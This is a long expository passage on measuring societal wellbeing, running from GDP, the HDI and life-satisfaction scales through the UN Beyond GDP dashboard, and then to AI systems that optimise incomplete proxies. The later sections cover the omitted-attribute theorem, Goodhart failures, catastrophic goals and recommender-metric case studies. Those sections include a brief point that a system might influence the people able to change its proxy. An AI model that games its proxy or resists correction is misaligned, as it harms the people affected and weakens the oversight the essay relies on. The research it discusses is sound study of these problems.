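GDP is the market value of the finished goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Nobody designed it to measure wellbeing, and Simon Kuznets, who helped develop national income accounting, warned against using it that way. *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, reports that governments and international organisations do so anyway, and that they use GDP to allocate money and compare countries.

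GDP passes a few of the tests for a measure of societal health. People in rich countries generally live longer than people in poor ones, and growth has paid for many schools and clinics. But its content is far too narrow, since it leaves out unpaid care, pollution and the way income is divided. A pound counts the same whether it goes to someone rich or someone poor. GDP also rises for reasons unrelated to how people's lives are going. It goes up if Nell's neighbour stops looking after his mother and pays a carer to do the same work, or if the air gets worse and residents buy inhalers.

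The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP reports that the world economy shrank in only two years between 1980 and 2025, while many countries saw growing distrust of their governments. It also reports that in Eastern Africa, median GDP per head rose from $509 to $846 between 2003 and 2014, and an index of how much of the region's biodiversity remains intact fell from 73% to 68%. GDP can therefore rise while other parts of a society's health decline, so it can't measure the whole. These figures don't prove that growth caused the declines, or that things would have gone better without it.

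### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme has published the HDI since 1990, partly under the influence of Sen's work on capabilities. It combines life expectancy, schooling and national income per head. Each becomes a score between 0 and 1, and the index is their geometric mean:

HDI = (H × E × Y)^(1/3)

In the Human Development Index, the health score *H* is 0 at a life expectancy of 20 years and 1 at 85. The education score *E* covers schooling. The income score *Y* runs from $100 to $75,000 on a logarithmic scale, so an extra dollar counts for less in a rich country. This scale and the inclusion of health and schooling make the index an improvement on GDP, but it still omits safety, trust, inequality and the natural environment.

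Early critics, including the economist Mark McGillivray in 1991, objected that the HDI ranked countries much as income alone did. A passage that Jacobs and Wallach quote points out that people distrust a new measure if it departs from the established one, but have little use for it if it matches exactly. The HDI's defenders can point to exceptions such as Sri Lanka, where people live long lives on modest incomes. Its HDI rank has usually been well above its income rank, a difference that GDP tables don't show.

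A more serious problem is that a year of life expectancy is worth far less income in the index for a poor country than for a rich one, even though the formula gives its three scores equal exponents. In a country with an income of $1,000 per head and a life expectancy of 60, income has to rise by only about $60 to offset a one-year fall in life expectancy. In a country with an income of $50,000 and a life expectancy of 80, it has to rise by about $5,550. The economist Martin Ravallion drew attention to this pattern in 2012.

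Part of the gap is defensible, because a dollar matters less to rich people. As shares of income, the two prices are 6% and 11%, which is a much less shocking difference. But the poorer country's HDI would still fall if it gave up $100 per person to give everyone another year of life. Probably nobody chose equal exponents to get that result.

### Asking people to rate their lives

A survey can let respondents decide what matters to their wellbeing and how much. The usual question is how satisfied they are with their lives overall, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). The UN group uses a version from the polling company Gallup, in which people picture a ladder with their best possible life at the top and say which step they are on.

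British officials can already use such answers to appraise public spending. The unit is the WELLBY, a one-point rise on the scale for one person for one year. A lunch club that raised 20 people's answers by half a point for two years would produce 20 WELLBYs, and a council could compare that with how many the same money would produce at a clinic.

People's ratings of their own feelings predict what later happens to them, which is evidence that the ratings don't mostly reflect passing influences such as the weather. In *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings* (2022), Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald used surveys that had followed tens of thousands of people in Britain, Germany and Australia, in some cases for decades. People who gave low ratings were more likely to later leave their job, partner or neighbourhood, and to end up in hospital. A single rating predicted these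 events better than a set of economic and social facts about the person. Jan-Emmanuel De Neve and Oswald found in 2012 that the sibling who was more satisfied with life when young tended to earn more as an adult, which makes family background a less likely explanation for the link between ratings and later outcomes.

So the ratings have predictive validity, but predicting who will quit only requires them to be in roughly the right order. To add up WELLBYs, the council also needs the step from 5 to 6 to be worth as much as the step from 6 to 7, and worth the same to Nell as to her neighbour.

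The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang challenged this assumption in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019). Suppose everyone in one village answers 6, while in another village two residents in three answer 5 and the rest answer 7. The first village has the higher average, 6 against 5.67. Now suppose that an answer of 7 stands for a life worth 10 on the council's own scale, while 5 and 6 mean what they seem to mean. The averages become 6 and 6.67, so the second village ranks higher. The survey can't rule this out, because it shows that 7 is better than 6 but not by how much. The ranking is certain to hold only when one village does at least as well at every level of the scale, which is seldom true of real groups. Bond and Lang took nine well-known areas of happiness research and reversed the standard result in each by stretching the scale in ways they considered plausible. Their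 tests also consistently suggested that different groups turn feelings into answers in different ways.

Survey answers can mislead when groups judge their situations by different standards. In data analysed by Gary King and colleagues (2004), Chinese respondents reported having more say over their government than Mexican respondents did, although Mexican voters had recently voted out a party that had governed for 71 years. All respondents also rated how much say the same fictional people had. Judging by these ratings, the Chinese respondents had a much lower standard for having a say, and correcting for this reversed the order.

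One reply economists have made to Bond and Lang is to compare medians instead of averages. The middle resident answers 6 in the first village and 5 in the second, and stretching the scale cannot change which of them is better off. Le-Yu Chen and colleagues (2022) reworked some earlier findings this way and got broadly similar results. But the median is not much use to a council that cares about the people at the bottom, because it stays the same however badly they do.

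Another reply is that reversing a result often requires extreme stretching. Kaiser and Oswald found that the chance of leaving a job or a partner falls almost in a straight line as ratings rise, as one would expect if people space the numbers fairly evenly. This assumes that the chance of leaving is proportional to how bad things are, which nobody has shown. In *Happy Times* (2023), Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer tried to measure the spacing directly, using response times. People take longer to answer when they are torn between two options, so response times indicate how close someone is to the boundary between a 6 and a 7. Their data contradicted the usual statistical assumptions in some cases but mostly supported the conclusions researchers had drawn with them.

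Bond and Lang are right that ratings alone can't establish which of two groups has the higher average, but replies to their argument suggest that a reversal is unlikely when the differences are large. The county would do best to follow the same residents over several years. If Nell always answers a point higher than someone else in her position would, that habit cancels out when the council looks at changes. Looking at changes won't correct the problem if she uses only the numbers from 6 to 8, because even large changes in her life will look small.

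Even if Nell reports her good mood accurately, it may reflect how little she has come to expect. The question also covers only people alive now, so a county could score well while depleting its soil and water supply.

### The UN group's 31 indicators

In the 2024 Pact for the Future, the UN's member states asked for a broader set of measures. The Secretary-General appointed the expert group in May 2025, and it published its proposal a year later. The group recommends a *dashboard*, a set of indicators that governments would publish side by side without combining them.

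Five of the 31 indicators cover peace, human rights and respect for the planet, which the group calls foundational principles. These indicators include deaths in armed conflict and greenhouse gas emissions. Fourteen cover current wellbeing, from household income and healthy life expectancy to the share of people who felt lonely for much of the previous day. Six cover inequality, including the wealth share of the richest 1%. The last six cover what a country will leave to future residents, such as buildings and machinery, natural assets, and the share of people who say most people can be trusted.

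The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP preferred indicators that were easy to understand, relevant to policy, and backed by agreed methods and regular data from much of the world. It took nearly half of its indicators from the Sustainable Development Goals. People it consulted asked for a small set and warned against indicators that were politically sensitive or based on disputed methods. At a UN trade conference in October 2025, speakers were still calling for 15 to 20 indicators (United Nations, 2026).

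These rules are reasonable for getting nearly 200 governments to agree, but they don't test whether an indicator is valid. Preferring existing data favours whatever statistical offices already found easy to count, and warning against sensitive topics is most likely to exclude the things governments do badly.

The group acknowledges that loneliness is only one part of social cohesion, and that the dashboard's indicators of health and life satisfaction don't fully capture mental health. It found no comprehensive indicators for the effects countries have on each other, so the dashboard would show the county nothing about the patients across its border. It also left out things that produce wellbeing, such as research and good government, to limit the dashboard to outcomes. Many of the data are patchy. Only 26% of countries produce figures on whether people feel safe walking alone after dark,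 and only 18% on whether people were satisfied with their last experience of public services. When the group was writing in early 2026, the latest figures for fine particles in city air were from 2019.

Governments began discussing the proposal in May 2026. More than 160 governments and organisations submitted comments over the summer, and a paper sent to member states in September summarised the comments. Some want no headline number, some want a few, and others want a single index. On 10 November the United Nations announced that talks had resumed, with Spain and Malaysia leading them towards a General Assembly resolution. Mexico has already matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own statistics, and Britain tracks 59 indicators of its own.

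### Indicators for AI projects

The council can't tell from a national dashboard whether its budget system is doing any good, because too many other things also affect the county. In 2020 the engineering association IEEE published a procedure for judging the effect of a single system. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues, who helped to write the procedure, list its twelve domains in *IEEE 7010* (2020) as affect (people's moods and emotions), community, culture, education, economy, environment, human settlements, health, government, psychological wellbeing, satisfaction with life, and work.

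An organisation that follows the procedure first asks users and other affected people what the system might do to them. It then picks indicators from the relevant domains and records where each came from and why it chose it. Before and after launch, it collects data from those people and from a similar population that doesn't use the system. It then changes the system based on the results. The county might compare villages whose budgets the software divides with similar villages elsewhere.

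The twelve domains cover more of life than the HDI, and the procedure also considers people who never use the software. But the procedure is voluntary and organisations choose their own indicators, so a company whose app makes people lonelier could track education and work instead. Schiff and colleagues concede that it is hard to attribute a change in wellbeing to one product, and when they wrote, there were no examples of the procedure in use.

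Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, go further and propose a score. Their "Flourishing Metrics" cover physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing, and combine surveys with records such as sickness absence and air quality. The aggregate is

F = ω₁PW + ω₂EW + ω₃FW + ω₄RW + ω₅SW + ω₆PLW

where the letters stand for the six dimensions in that order and the weights ω add up to 1. The weights are supposed to represent society's preferences, and the authors say plainly that they have not worked out what those are. They also say that the score isn't ready to serve as an AI system's reward.

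A large gain in one dimension can hide a loss in another when the dimensions are summed, so they add safeguards. A project should go ahead only if the total improves, no important dimension falls below an agreed floor, and no group of people suffers an unacceptable loss. The result should also hold up under other reasonable weights, and no feasible alternative should do better. In their invented example, a company introduces AI, raises output by 15% and cuts errors by 12%, but its workers lose autonomy, security and meaning in their work. This would count as a success in an ordinary business case, but under their rules the company would have to redesign the project.

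### Why an index needs weights

The council can publish a dashboard and let residents make of it what they like. Its budget system has to choose one budget, though, and a list of indicators doesn't tell it which. Suppose two towns have these scores out of 100:

| | Income | Health | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Town B | 60 | 65 | 65 |

With equal weights, B leads by 63.3 to 60. If income gets 60% of the weight and the others 20% each, A leads by 68 to 62. When health and trust share the remaining weight equally, A and B tie at an income weight of three sevenths, or about 43%, and A leads above that. The table does not show whether the weight should be above or below 43%, and neither would more accurate figures for trust, because the weight depends on how much trust matters compared with income.

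Even with equal weights, the result depends on a choice about where each scale begins and ends. Suppose the council decides that no town in the country could score below 40 on income, and rescales income so that 40 becomes 0 and 100 stays at 100. A's income score becomes 66.7 and B's becomes 33.3. With equal weights, A now leads by 55.6 to 54.4, although neither town has changed. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP calls equal weighting, as in the HDI, "essentially arbitrary" because it treats one unit of health as worth one unit of education without any argument for doing so.

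Statistical methods can produce weights without anyone appearing to choose them. One common technique gives most weight to indicators that rise and fall together. If income and health tend to move together across towns and trust doesn't, trust gets a small weight, however much residents care about it. The council could instead ask experts or the public, but their answers would depend on how it worded the question and whom it invited. Or it could weight each score by how strongly it predicts residents' life satisfaction. This at least starts from what people report about their own lives, and it would let the system score budgets that nobody has tried yet. But all the doubts about the 0-to-10 scale would apply to these weights too.

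The expert group discussed this at length but failed to agree on a headline number. One option it considered starts from household income, adjusts it for inequality, and then makes a deduction when health or the environment falls short of a benchmark, though somebody would still have to decide how much to deduct.

Some comparisons need no weights. A third town with scores of 55, 60 and 60 is below B on every measure, so B ranks higher under any weights. Floors like those Ruan and colleagues propose can also settle a comparison. A minimum of 45 for trust would rule out A whatever its income, but a minimum of 35 would not, so the council has to defend its choice of floor much as it would a weight.

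### Missing data, bad measures and things that may resist measurement

The county's indicators could fall short in three ways, and each calls for a different response. The simplest is that nobody has collected the data. The council may have no figures on loneliness because it never asked, and a survey would provide them for everyone except the people surveys do not reach. Most of the blanks in the UN dashboard are like this. Statisticians know how to fill them, but doing so costs money.

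Sometimes the data exist but measure the wrong thing, as hospitals' excellent records of what patients cost did. Ruan and colleagues point out that greater use of a support service can mean that more people are in distress or that the service has become easier to reach. They still suggest divorce rates as one sign of how relationships are faring, although a rising rate could mean that more marriages are failing or that more people can afford to leave bad ones. Collecting such figures faster increases a system's confidence but not its accuracy, and optimising them can do damage. The remedy is to find out what else affects the figure, usually by checking it against a different kind of evidence, such as interviews.

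There may also be things that no indicator can capture. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP says this of torture, forced disappearances and crimes against humanity, and wants legal commitments and qualitative monitoring alongside the numbers. Victims of torture can be counted, just as the dashboard counts homicides, but the officials who would have to report torture often work for the state that commits it, so a low figure may only mean that the state hides its crimes well. Including torture in an index also creates a moral problem, because a country can then make up for it with better schools. Torture isn't something to trade off, so a rule against it would serve better than a weight in the index.

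### Are some goods irreducibly social?

In *Irreducibly Social Goods* (1990), the philosopher Charles Taylor argued that some of what is good about a society does not consist of benefits to its individual members. This is a more fundamental reason to think that data about individuals must leave something out.

He starts from ordinary public goods, such as a dam that protects a valley from floods. Nobody can build a dam that protects only one house, so the households have to provide it together. But the dam is good only because it keeps each household dry. If the households could stay dry some other way, they would lose nothing by doing without it.

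Suppose that people in the county have a custom of speaking to each other frankly and as equals, whatever their jobs. When Nell tells the council leader that he is talking nonsense, her remark counts as frankness between equals, rather than insolence, only because everyone present shares an understanding of how people may talk to each other. Taylor compares this with language, where a word means something only because a whole community uses it. If Nell's frankness is good, he argues, then the shared understanding behind it is good too. Unlike the dam, which is only a means, this understanding is part of what makes her remark the kind of act it is. Some goods, such as friendship, also depend on the people involved valuing them together. An inventory that goes through the residents one at a time will therefore miss these goods.

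The reply is that such goods matter only through the lives of individuals. A custom may take a whole community to create and still be good only for the people in it. Similarly, a duet takes two singers, but its value can consist entirely of what it does for them and their listeners. If the county's frankness made nobody's life better, it is hard to see why anyone should want to preserve it. Taylor can answer that nobody can describe the benefit to Nell without mentioning the custom. That is true, but it shows only that the benefit involves other people, which doesn't stop it from being a benefit to her.

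This reply seems to succeed against Taylor's general conclusion, but some measures that add up individual answers still fail. For example, a village choir might have 20 singers and need at least 15 to perform. If the council asks what would be lost if any one singer left, the answer is close to nothing each time, and so is the total of all 20 answers. But if six leave, the choir closes and everyone loses it. The expert group makes a similar point when it says that adding up individual experiences can't capture safety, inclusion or resilience. Ruan and colleagues go further with "emergent goodness", the ways in which a community is good beyond what it contributes to any particular person. They suggest tracking it through measures of social cohesion and belonging, although most such measures also add up individual answers.

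A social welfare function can account for the loss of the choir if somebody forecasts that it will close. The system then compares everyone's wellbeing in the county with and without the choir, and the loss appears in the residents' own scores. In this case the council needs better forecasting, which it can get without accepting Taylor's conclusion.

In other cases, it does matter which view is right. Suppose a valley's dialect dies out over two generations. The children grow up speaking the standard language, have friends and good jobs, and live as well as their grandparents did. The grandparents never minded the change. On the individualist view, nothing bad has happened, while on Taylor's view, the valley has lost something of value. No survey could settle the disagreement, because both sides could agree on every fact about every resident. If the council agrees with Taylor, it has to give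 the dialect its own term in the formula and decide how many clinic appointments the dialect is worth.

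## What happens when a machine optimises an incomplete measure?

Suppose the council never agrees on how to measure trust between neighbours, so it leaves trust out and sets its budget system to raise a score based on income and health. The omission does limited damage when officials use the figures only as information, because they also talk to residents and can see a boarded-up village hall. The system has only the score, so if closing halls frees money for anything that raises it, a thorough enough search will find the budgets that close them.

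### The omitted-attribute theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when this has to happen. They describe the world as a list of *L* attributes that people care about, and assume that people are better off when any of them rises. Raising any attribute uses up something scarce, such as money, land or attention, which leaves less for the others. The designer gives the system a proxy that covers only *J* of the *L* attributes and rises with each of those. The system then changes the world gradually, within its resource limits, until the proxy is as high as possible.

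Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If the system settled with trust above its lowest value, reducing trust slightly would free resources that the system could use to raise income. That would raise the proxy, so the system couldn't have settled. The argument works for any method of optimisation, and it doesn't require the system to aim to reduce trust.

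In the county's case, say the council has £12 million to spend on income, health and trust, through job training, clinics and village halls. The true welfare of its residents is

W = √income + √health + √trust

with each amount in millions of pounds. The square roots mean that each extra million does less good than the one before. The council now spends £3 million on each purpose and leaves £3 million unspent. It gives the system the same formula without the last term.

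| | Income | Health | Trust | Proxy | True welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| Unspent money used up | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 4.24 | 5.97 |
| Proxy at its highest | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| Best for residents | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |

The system first puts the unspent money into income and health, which raises true welfare from 5.20 to 5.97, almost the best the county can do. After that, it can raise the proxy only by taking money from trust, and welfare falls from the first pound it moves, because extra money at that point adds to welfare at a rate of 0.24 per million spent on income and 0.29 per million spent on trust. By the time the halls have no money left, welfare is 4.90, lower than before the council bought the software. The proxy rises throughout, so an official who watches only the proxy would see nothing wrong. A short trial would also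 have gone well, because the gains come first.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the same pattern with a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, varied content and the wellbeing of the community. They test every possible proxy that covers two of these four goals, and in each case users eventually end up worse off than at the start.

### How large can the loss be?

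Welfare can rise even when an attribute falls to its minimum. If a law guaranteed the halls half a million pounds, the system would stop at (5.75, 5.75, 0.5), where welfare is 5.50. Residents would have lost a lot of trust but would still be better off than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives two conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually takes welfare below any given level, however low. First, the possible states that are at least as good as that level must form a closed and bounded (*compact*) set. Roughly, a state far enough away in any direction must be either impossible or worse than the given level. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to bring welfare below that level.

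Diminishing returns are enough to satisfy the first condition in simple cases, where each attribute contributes separately to welfare. Most things people value have diminishing returns, so this condition is plausible. The county avoids an unlimited loss because of the second condition. Its spending on trust can't fall below zero, and the square root of zero is zero, so losing all its trust lowers welfare by only 1.73 points. If the true formula used logarithms instead of square roots, welfare would fall without limit as spending on trust approached zero. Which curve is right depends on whether a county can function when nobody trusts anybody, and that can't be determined from the theorem.

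The most questionable assumption is that the attributes compete. If people get to know their neighbours in a clinic's waiting room, spending on health also builds some trust, and leaving trust out of the proxy does less harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell could reply that a system will eventually exhaust these overlaps and have to make trade-offs. That is true of a system that optimises to the limit, but many real systems stop well short of it. The theorem is therefore better evidence about which way a powerful optimiser will push than about how far a particular piece of software will go.

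### Protecting what the proxy omits

One remedy is to forbid the system to change anything the proxy leaves out. In the county, the system would stop at (4.5, 4.5, 3) and keep nearly all the possible gain. The halls' budget is easy enough to freeze, but trust is much harder because it also depends on where the schools are and whether the buses run. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is difficult to keep a system from affecting a large and unknown set of things.

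Alternatively, the council could inspect the results at regular intervals and change the proxy or switch the system off. If the system may waste resources, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately, because it could destroy a great deal of trust for a tiny rise in income. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is *efficient*, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only to free resources for something in the proxy. The council can then guarantee an improvement by including the attributes that currently give residents the most welfare per unit of resources and letting the system take only a small step before the next inspection. At (4.5, 4.5, 3), the council must therefore include trust in the proxy.

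The two remedies work best together. At each inspection the council picks the attribute that would gain most from extra money and the one that would lose least from a cut, lets the system move money between those two, and freezes the rest. Starting from (4.5, 4.5, 3), the system first gives income and trust £3.75 million each, which raises welfare to 5.994. It then gives health and trust £4.125 million each, which raises welfare to 5.999. Repeating this leads to the best division, (4, 4, 4).

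The council can do this without a complete formula if it can reliably tell which neglected thing now matters most. But it has to notice the damage before the system continues optimising, and it has to remain able to change the proxy. It may lose that ability if the system can influence the people who would make the change.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

A proxy can go wrong even if it leaves nothing out. *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind it in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

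*Regressional* failure comes from error in the measure. Suppose the council pilots 50 lunch clubs and funds the one with the best survey results. The winner is probably a good club that also had a lucky survey. If the clubs' real quality has variance V, the survey errors have variance E, and both follow a normal distribution, then

expected real lead = measured lead × V / (V + E)

If true scores and measurement errors have equal variances, a club that scores 8 points above average is really about 4 points above it. The council will be disappointed, but it has still made the best choice it could.

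*Extremal* failure happens when a system goes beyond the conditions in which anyone has observed the proxy working. If every past budget had spent about £3 million on trust, income and health would have predicted welfare almost perfectly, but they would fail to predict it for a budget that spent nothing on halls. A more powerful search makes this worse because it reaches budgets less like those already tried.

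In *causal* failure, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. Villages with busy libraries may be less lonely because sociable people like libraries. Paying residents to borrow books would then increase borrowing without reducing loneliness, as a randomised trial would show.

*Adversarial* failure involves somebody with goals of their own. If clinics receive money for short waiting lists, a manager can keep patients off the list until an appointment is almost available. The list gets shorter, but patients wait as long as before. More accurate data about the list won't help, so the council has to check with the patients or keep changing what it rewards.

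### Can an almost correct goal be dangerous?

The council's proxy doesn't have to be perfect if it is close to true welfare for every possible budget. Suppose it is never off by more than 0.1. At worst, it overrates the chosen budget by 0.1 and underrates the best one by 0.1, so residents lose at most 0.2. But nobody can check every budget, and testing a sample can show that large errors are rare without showing that there are none.

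Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove that a goal with only rare errors can be *catastrophic*. They call a goal catastrophic if optimising it ever harder, by any method, drives the expected value of the outcome, as people judge it, to the lowest possible level. In their example, a system controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. People value sending both trains straight on at 0.9 and diverting just one at 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which. Diverting both causes a crash, which people value at 0. A system that agrees with people about the first three outcomes but values the crash at 1 will crash the trains.

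If people regard no outcome as perfect, a catastrophic goal can pass any test that allows an error on even one outcome. Twenty switches have more than a million settings, so even an allowed error rate of one in a million is too lax. Catastrophic goals are easier to rule out when many outcomes are perfect, because they must then score all of those outcomes wrongly as well as overrate the worst one. If 30 of 100 outcomes are perfect and the others vary in value, a test that allows errors on up to 30% of outcomes rules out every catastrophic goal.

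When the world varies continuously, no test of this sort is strict enough. Cross and colleagues start with people's true values and add a spike at the worst possible state. The spike is higher than every other value but so thin that a sample will almost certainly miss it.

They also look at goals that include everything people care about but give it the wrong weights, which the omitted-attribute theorem doesn't cover. Maximising a proxy that rises with every attribute always leads to a state where nothing can improve unless something else gets worse. The worst of these states is the worst outcome that wrong weights can produce. In the county, that means spending all £12 million on a single purpose, which gives a welfare of 3.46. A system that maximised 3 × income + health + trust would do this, and residents would be worse off than if the council had left trust out.

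But this theorem also suggests a simple protection. If the council requires at least £3 million for each purpose, the worst division the system can choose is £6 million for one and £3 million for each of the others, which gives a welfare of 5.91. Any proxy that rises with all three would then raise residents' welfare above its starting level of 5.20, however bad the proxy's weights. The guarantee doesn't cover a fourth purpose that the council forgot to list.

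These proofs show that catastrophic goals exist, but Cross and colleagues note that they don't show how likely training is to produce one. A goal with a thin spike at the worst possible state is an odd thing for a system to learn. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make the stronger claim that almost any fixed goal based only on outcomes leads to catastrophe once the system pursuing it is capable enough. They argue that to avoid this, a designer would have to supply an impractical amount of information about what people want. In one of their examples, a program maintains the software of an electricity grid. If it acts at random, it will do little damage, because even getting a change accepted takes skill. A very skilled program is dangerous if its score leaves something out.

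Their argument assumes that nearly all the outcomes a very capable system could bring about are worthless to people. That assumption may be reasonable for a system that can rearrange the world, but the county's system can only divide £12 million between three purposes, and even its worst full budget scores 3.46. Restricting what a system can do can therefore protect people from a bad proxy, even when nobody knows how to improve the proxy.

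### Cost as a proxy for medical need

A bad proxy can cause harm without extreme optimisation. In one well-documented case, software picked American patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) compared the software's scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had more trouble getting care. The software therefore gave them lower scores than equally sick white patients.

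The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This would have raised the share of Black patients in the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%.

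The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic illnesses in total than white patients. When the researchers and the company replaced cost with a combination of cost and health, the excess fell by 84% to 7,758. In 2019 New York's regulators demanded that the manufacturer's parent company stop using the software unless it could show that the software didn't discriminate. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring healthcare providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination by such tools.

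This case supports the view that a bad proxy should be replaced with a better one. The repair was quick because the hospital already had records of patients' illnesses. But the new measure probably still understates the needs of people who struggle to get an appointment, because their illnesses can't be diagnosed and recorded until a doctor sees them.

### Facebook and YouTube change their metrics

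Social media companies have tried something like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's inspections, in which people look at the results and revise the proxy. *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) reconstructs two examples from public posts, interviews and a call with investors.

In 2011 YouTube was building a recommendation system that promised to increase the number of views. Cristos Goodrow, one of its engineering managers, wanted to maximise viewing time instead, because he thought people who watch seven minutes of a ten-minute video are happier than people who watch all of a one-minute video. The company later aimed for a billion hours a day. In 2016 its engineers found around 150 improvements, some of which added as little as 0.2% to viewing time. But Google, which owns YouTube, learned that people who watch for longer aren't necessarily having a good experience. From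 2015 YouTube also surveyed users on whether they were satisfied, and it added their answers to the system's objectives.

YouTube stopped recommending tabloid-style videos, such as one whose thumbnail showed a baby in a pot on a stove. The change had reduced viewing time by half a percent after three weeks, but after three months viewing time was higher than before. A company that judged the change by viewing time at three weeks would have reversed it.

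Facebook made a larger change in January 2018, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told product teams to focus on "meaningful social interactions" instead of relevant content. The company cited research that linked talking to friends online with higher wellbeing and passive scrolling with lower wellbeing. It asked a panel of thousands of users what they had found meaningful, and built a model to predict which posts would lead to such interactions. The company accepted some loss of use, as related changes to its video recommendations cut the time people spent on Facebook by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day.

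Stray found no sign that either company had consulted the people it meant to benefit, and neither published an evaluation of the results. Both metrics concern individual users, so they could rise while a community as a whole did worse. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on documents leaked by a former employee, Frances Haugen, in which Facebook's researchers warned that the new ranking rewarded outrage. European political parties had told the company that it had led them to post more attacks on their opponents. Angry arguments involve a lot of interaction, and many people would consider that interaction meaningful. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* treats Facebook's history as evidence that engineers have little control over the outcome, because people imitate whatever the ranking rewards and the ranking then adapts to them.

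*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) recommends that platforms exempt a group of users from design changes for at least 12 months and publish a comparison with everyone else. This would reveal slow effects that a three-week test misses, but not harm that reaches both groups, such as a nastier election campaign.

Chatbots have the same difficulty with slow effects. Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that developers rely too much on how satisfied people are with a reply at the time. They cite a year-long study in which cancer specialists who used AI became more productive at first and then gradually lost expertise. The evidence on companionship is more mixed. A chatbot might ease Nell's loneliness tonight and leave her less inclined to visit the hall next month, but some studies find that people who already have a moderate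 number of friends benefit in the long run too. A satisfaction rating after each chat couldn't distinguish these cases.

### Can the missing value be added?

If a score leaves something out, the natural fix is to add it. Several groups have tried this with social media feeds by making the score account for hostility between supporters of opposing parties.

In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) turned a survey scale for anti-democratic attitudes into a way of scoring posts. People scored the posts by hand, and 1,380 American partisans saw different versions of a feed. Moving high-scoring posts further down reduced hostility towards the other party by 0.25 standard deviations, and removing them reduced it by 0.20, without making the feed less engaging. In a later experiment with 558 participants, a language model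 scored the posts, and moving high-scoring ones down had the same effect.

Those participants were reading feeds that the researchers had prepared. Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, changed people's own feeds on X without the company's help. Their browser extension intercepted posts in batches of 35, identified the political ones and reordered each batch before the user saw it. In a ten-day experiment with 1,256 participants, those who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party about 2.1 points warmer on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more rated it cooler by a similar amount. Because the effect appeared in both directions, the posts are very likely the cause.

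Stray, Baker and colleagues report the largest trial so far in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026). They randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X, for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. Two alternatives promoted compassionate or thoughtful posts, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both parties would value. The fourth added posts that contradict stereotypes about each party, and the fifth added news from credible sources.

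Across all five, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues point out that this equals about two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarisation, though the number of years is large partly because the rise has been slow. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but 0.32 minutes a day more on X. So a platform can sometimes add a social aim to its ranking without losing its audience.

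The result is fragile on its own. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, and three passed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one passing. The reduction in polarisation is more believable because all five alternatives pointed in the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues had found an effect of similar size. In earlier experiments with Meta, Facebook's owner, researchers removed reshared posts or political advertisements, showed people less from like-minded sources, or put posts in chronological order. None of these changes affected polarisation, possibly because most of them altered where posts came from or their order in time without taking into account whether a post was hostile.

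Adding one value did not improve the others. Participants in the six-month trial reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly because of the versions that added news or challenged stereotypes. Their wellbeing, empathy for the other side and support for political violence didn't change, but their trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points out of 100. A county that cared most about trust might accept less pleasant feeds in exchange for that increase.

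The added value is also a proxy. Polarisation fell partly because people felt less warmly towards their own party, so a system that optimised this measure hard enough could score well by making everyone despise both parties equally. Stray warned in 2020 that a measure of polarisation may also fall because a minority has stopped speaking up.

Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, partly because politicians and other popular accounts would adapt to it. Their trial couldn't test this because it changed only what a few thousand people saw on their computers, not on their phones. Popular accounts might become more constructive, or they might learn which phrases the classifier scores as compassionate and add them to the attacks they already post.

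## How should one person's gain be weighed against another's loss?

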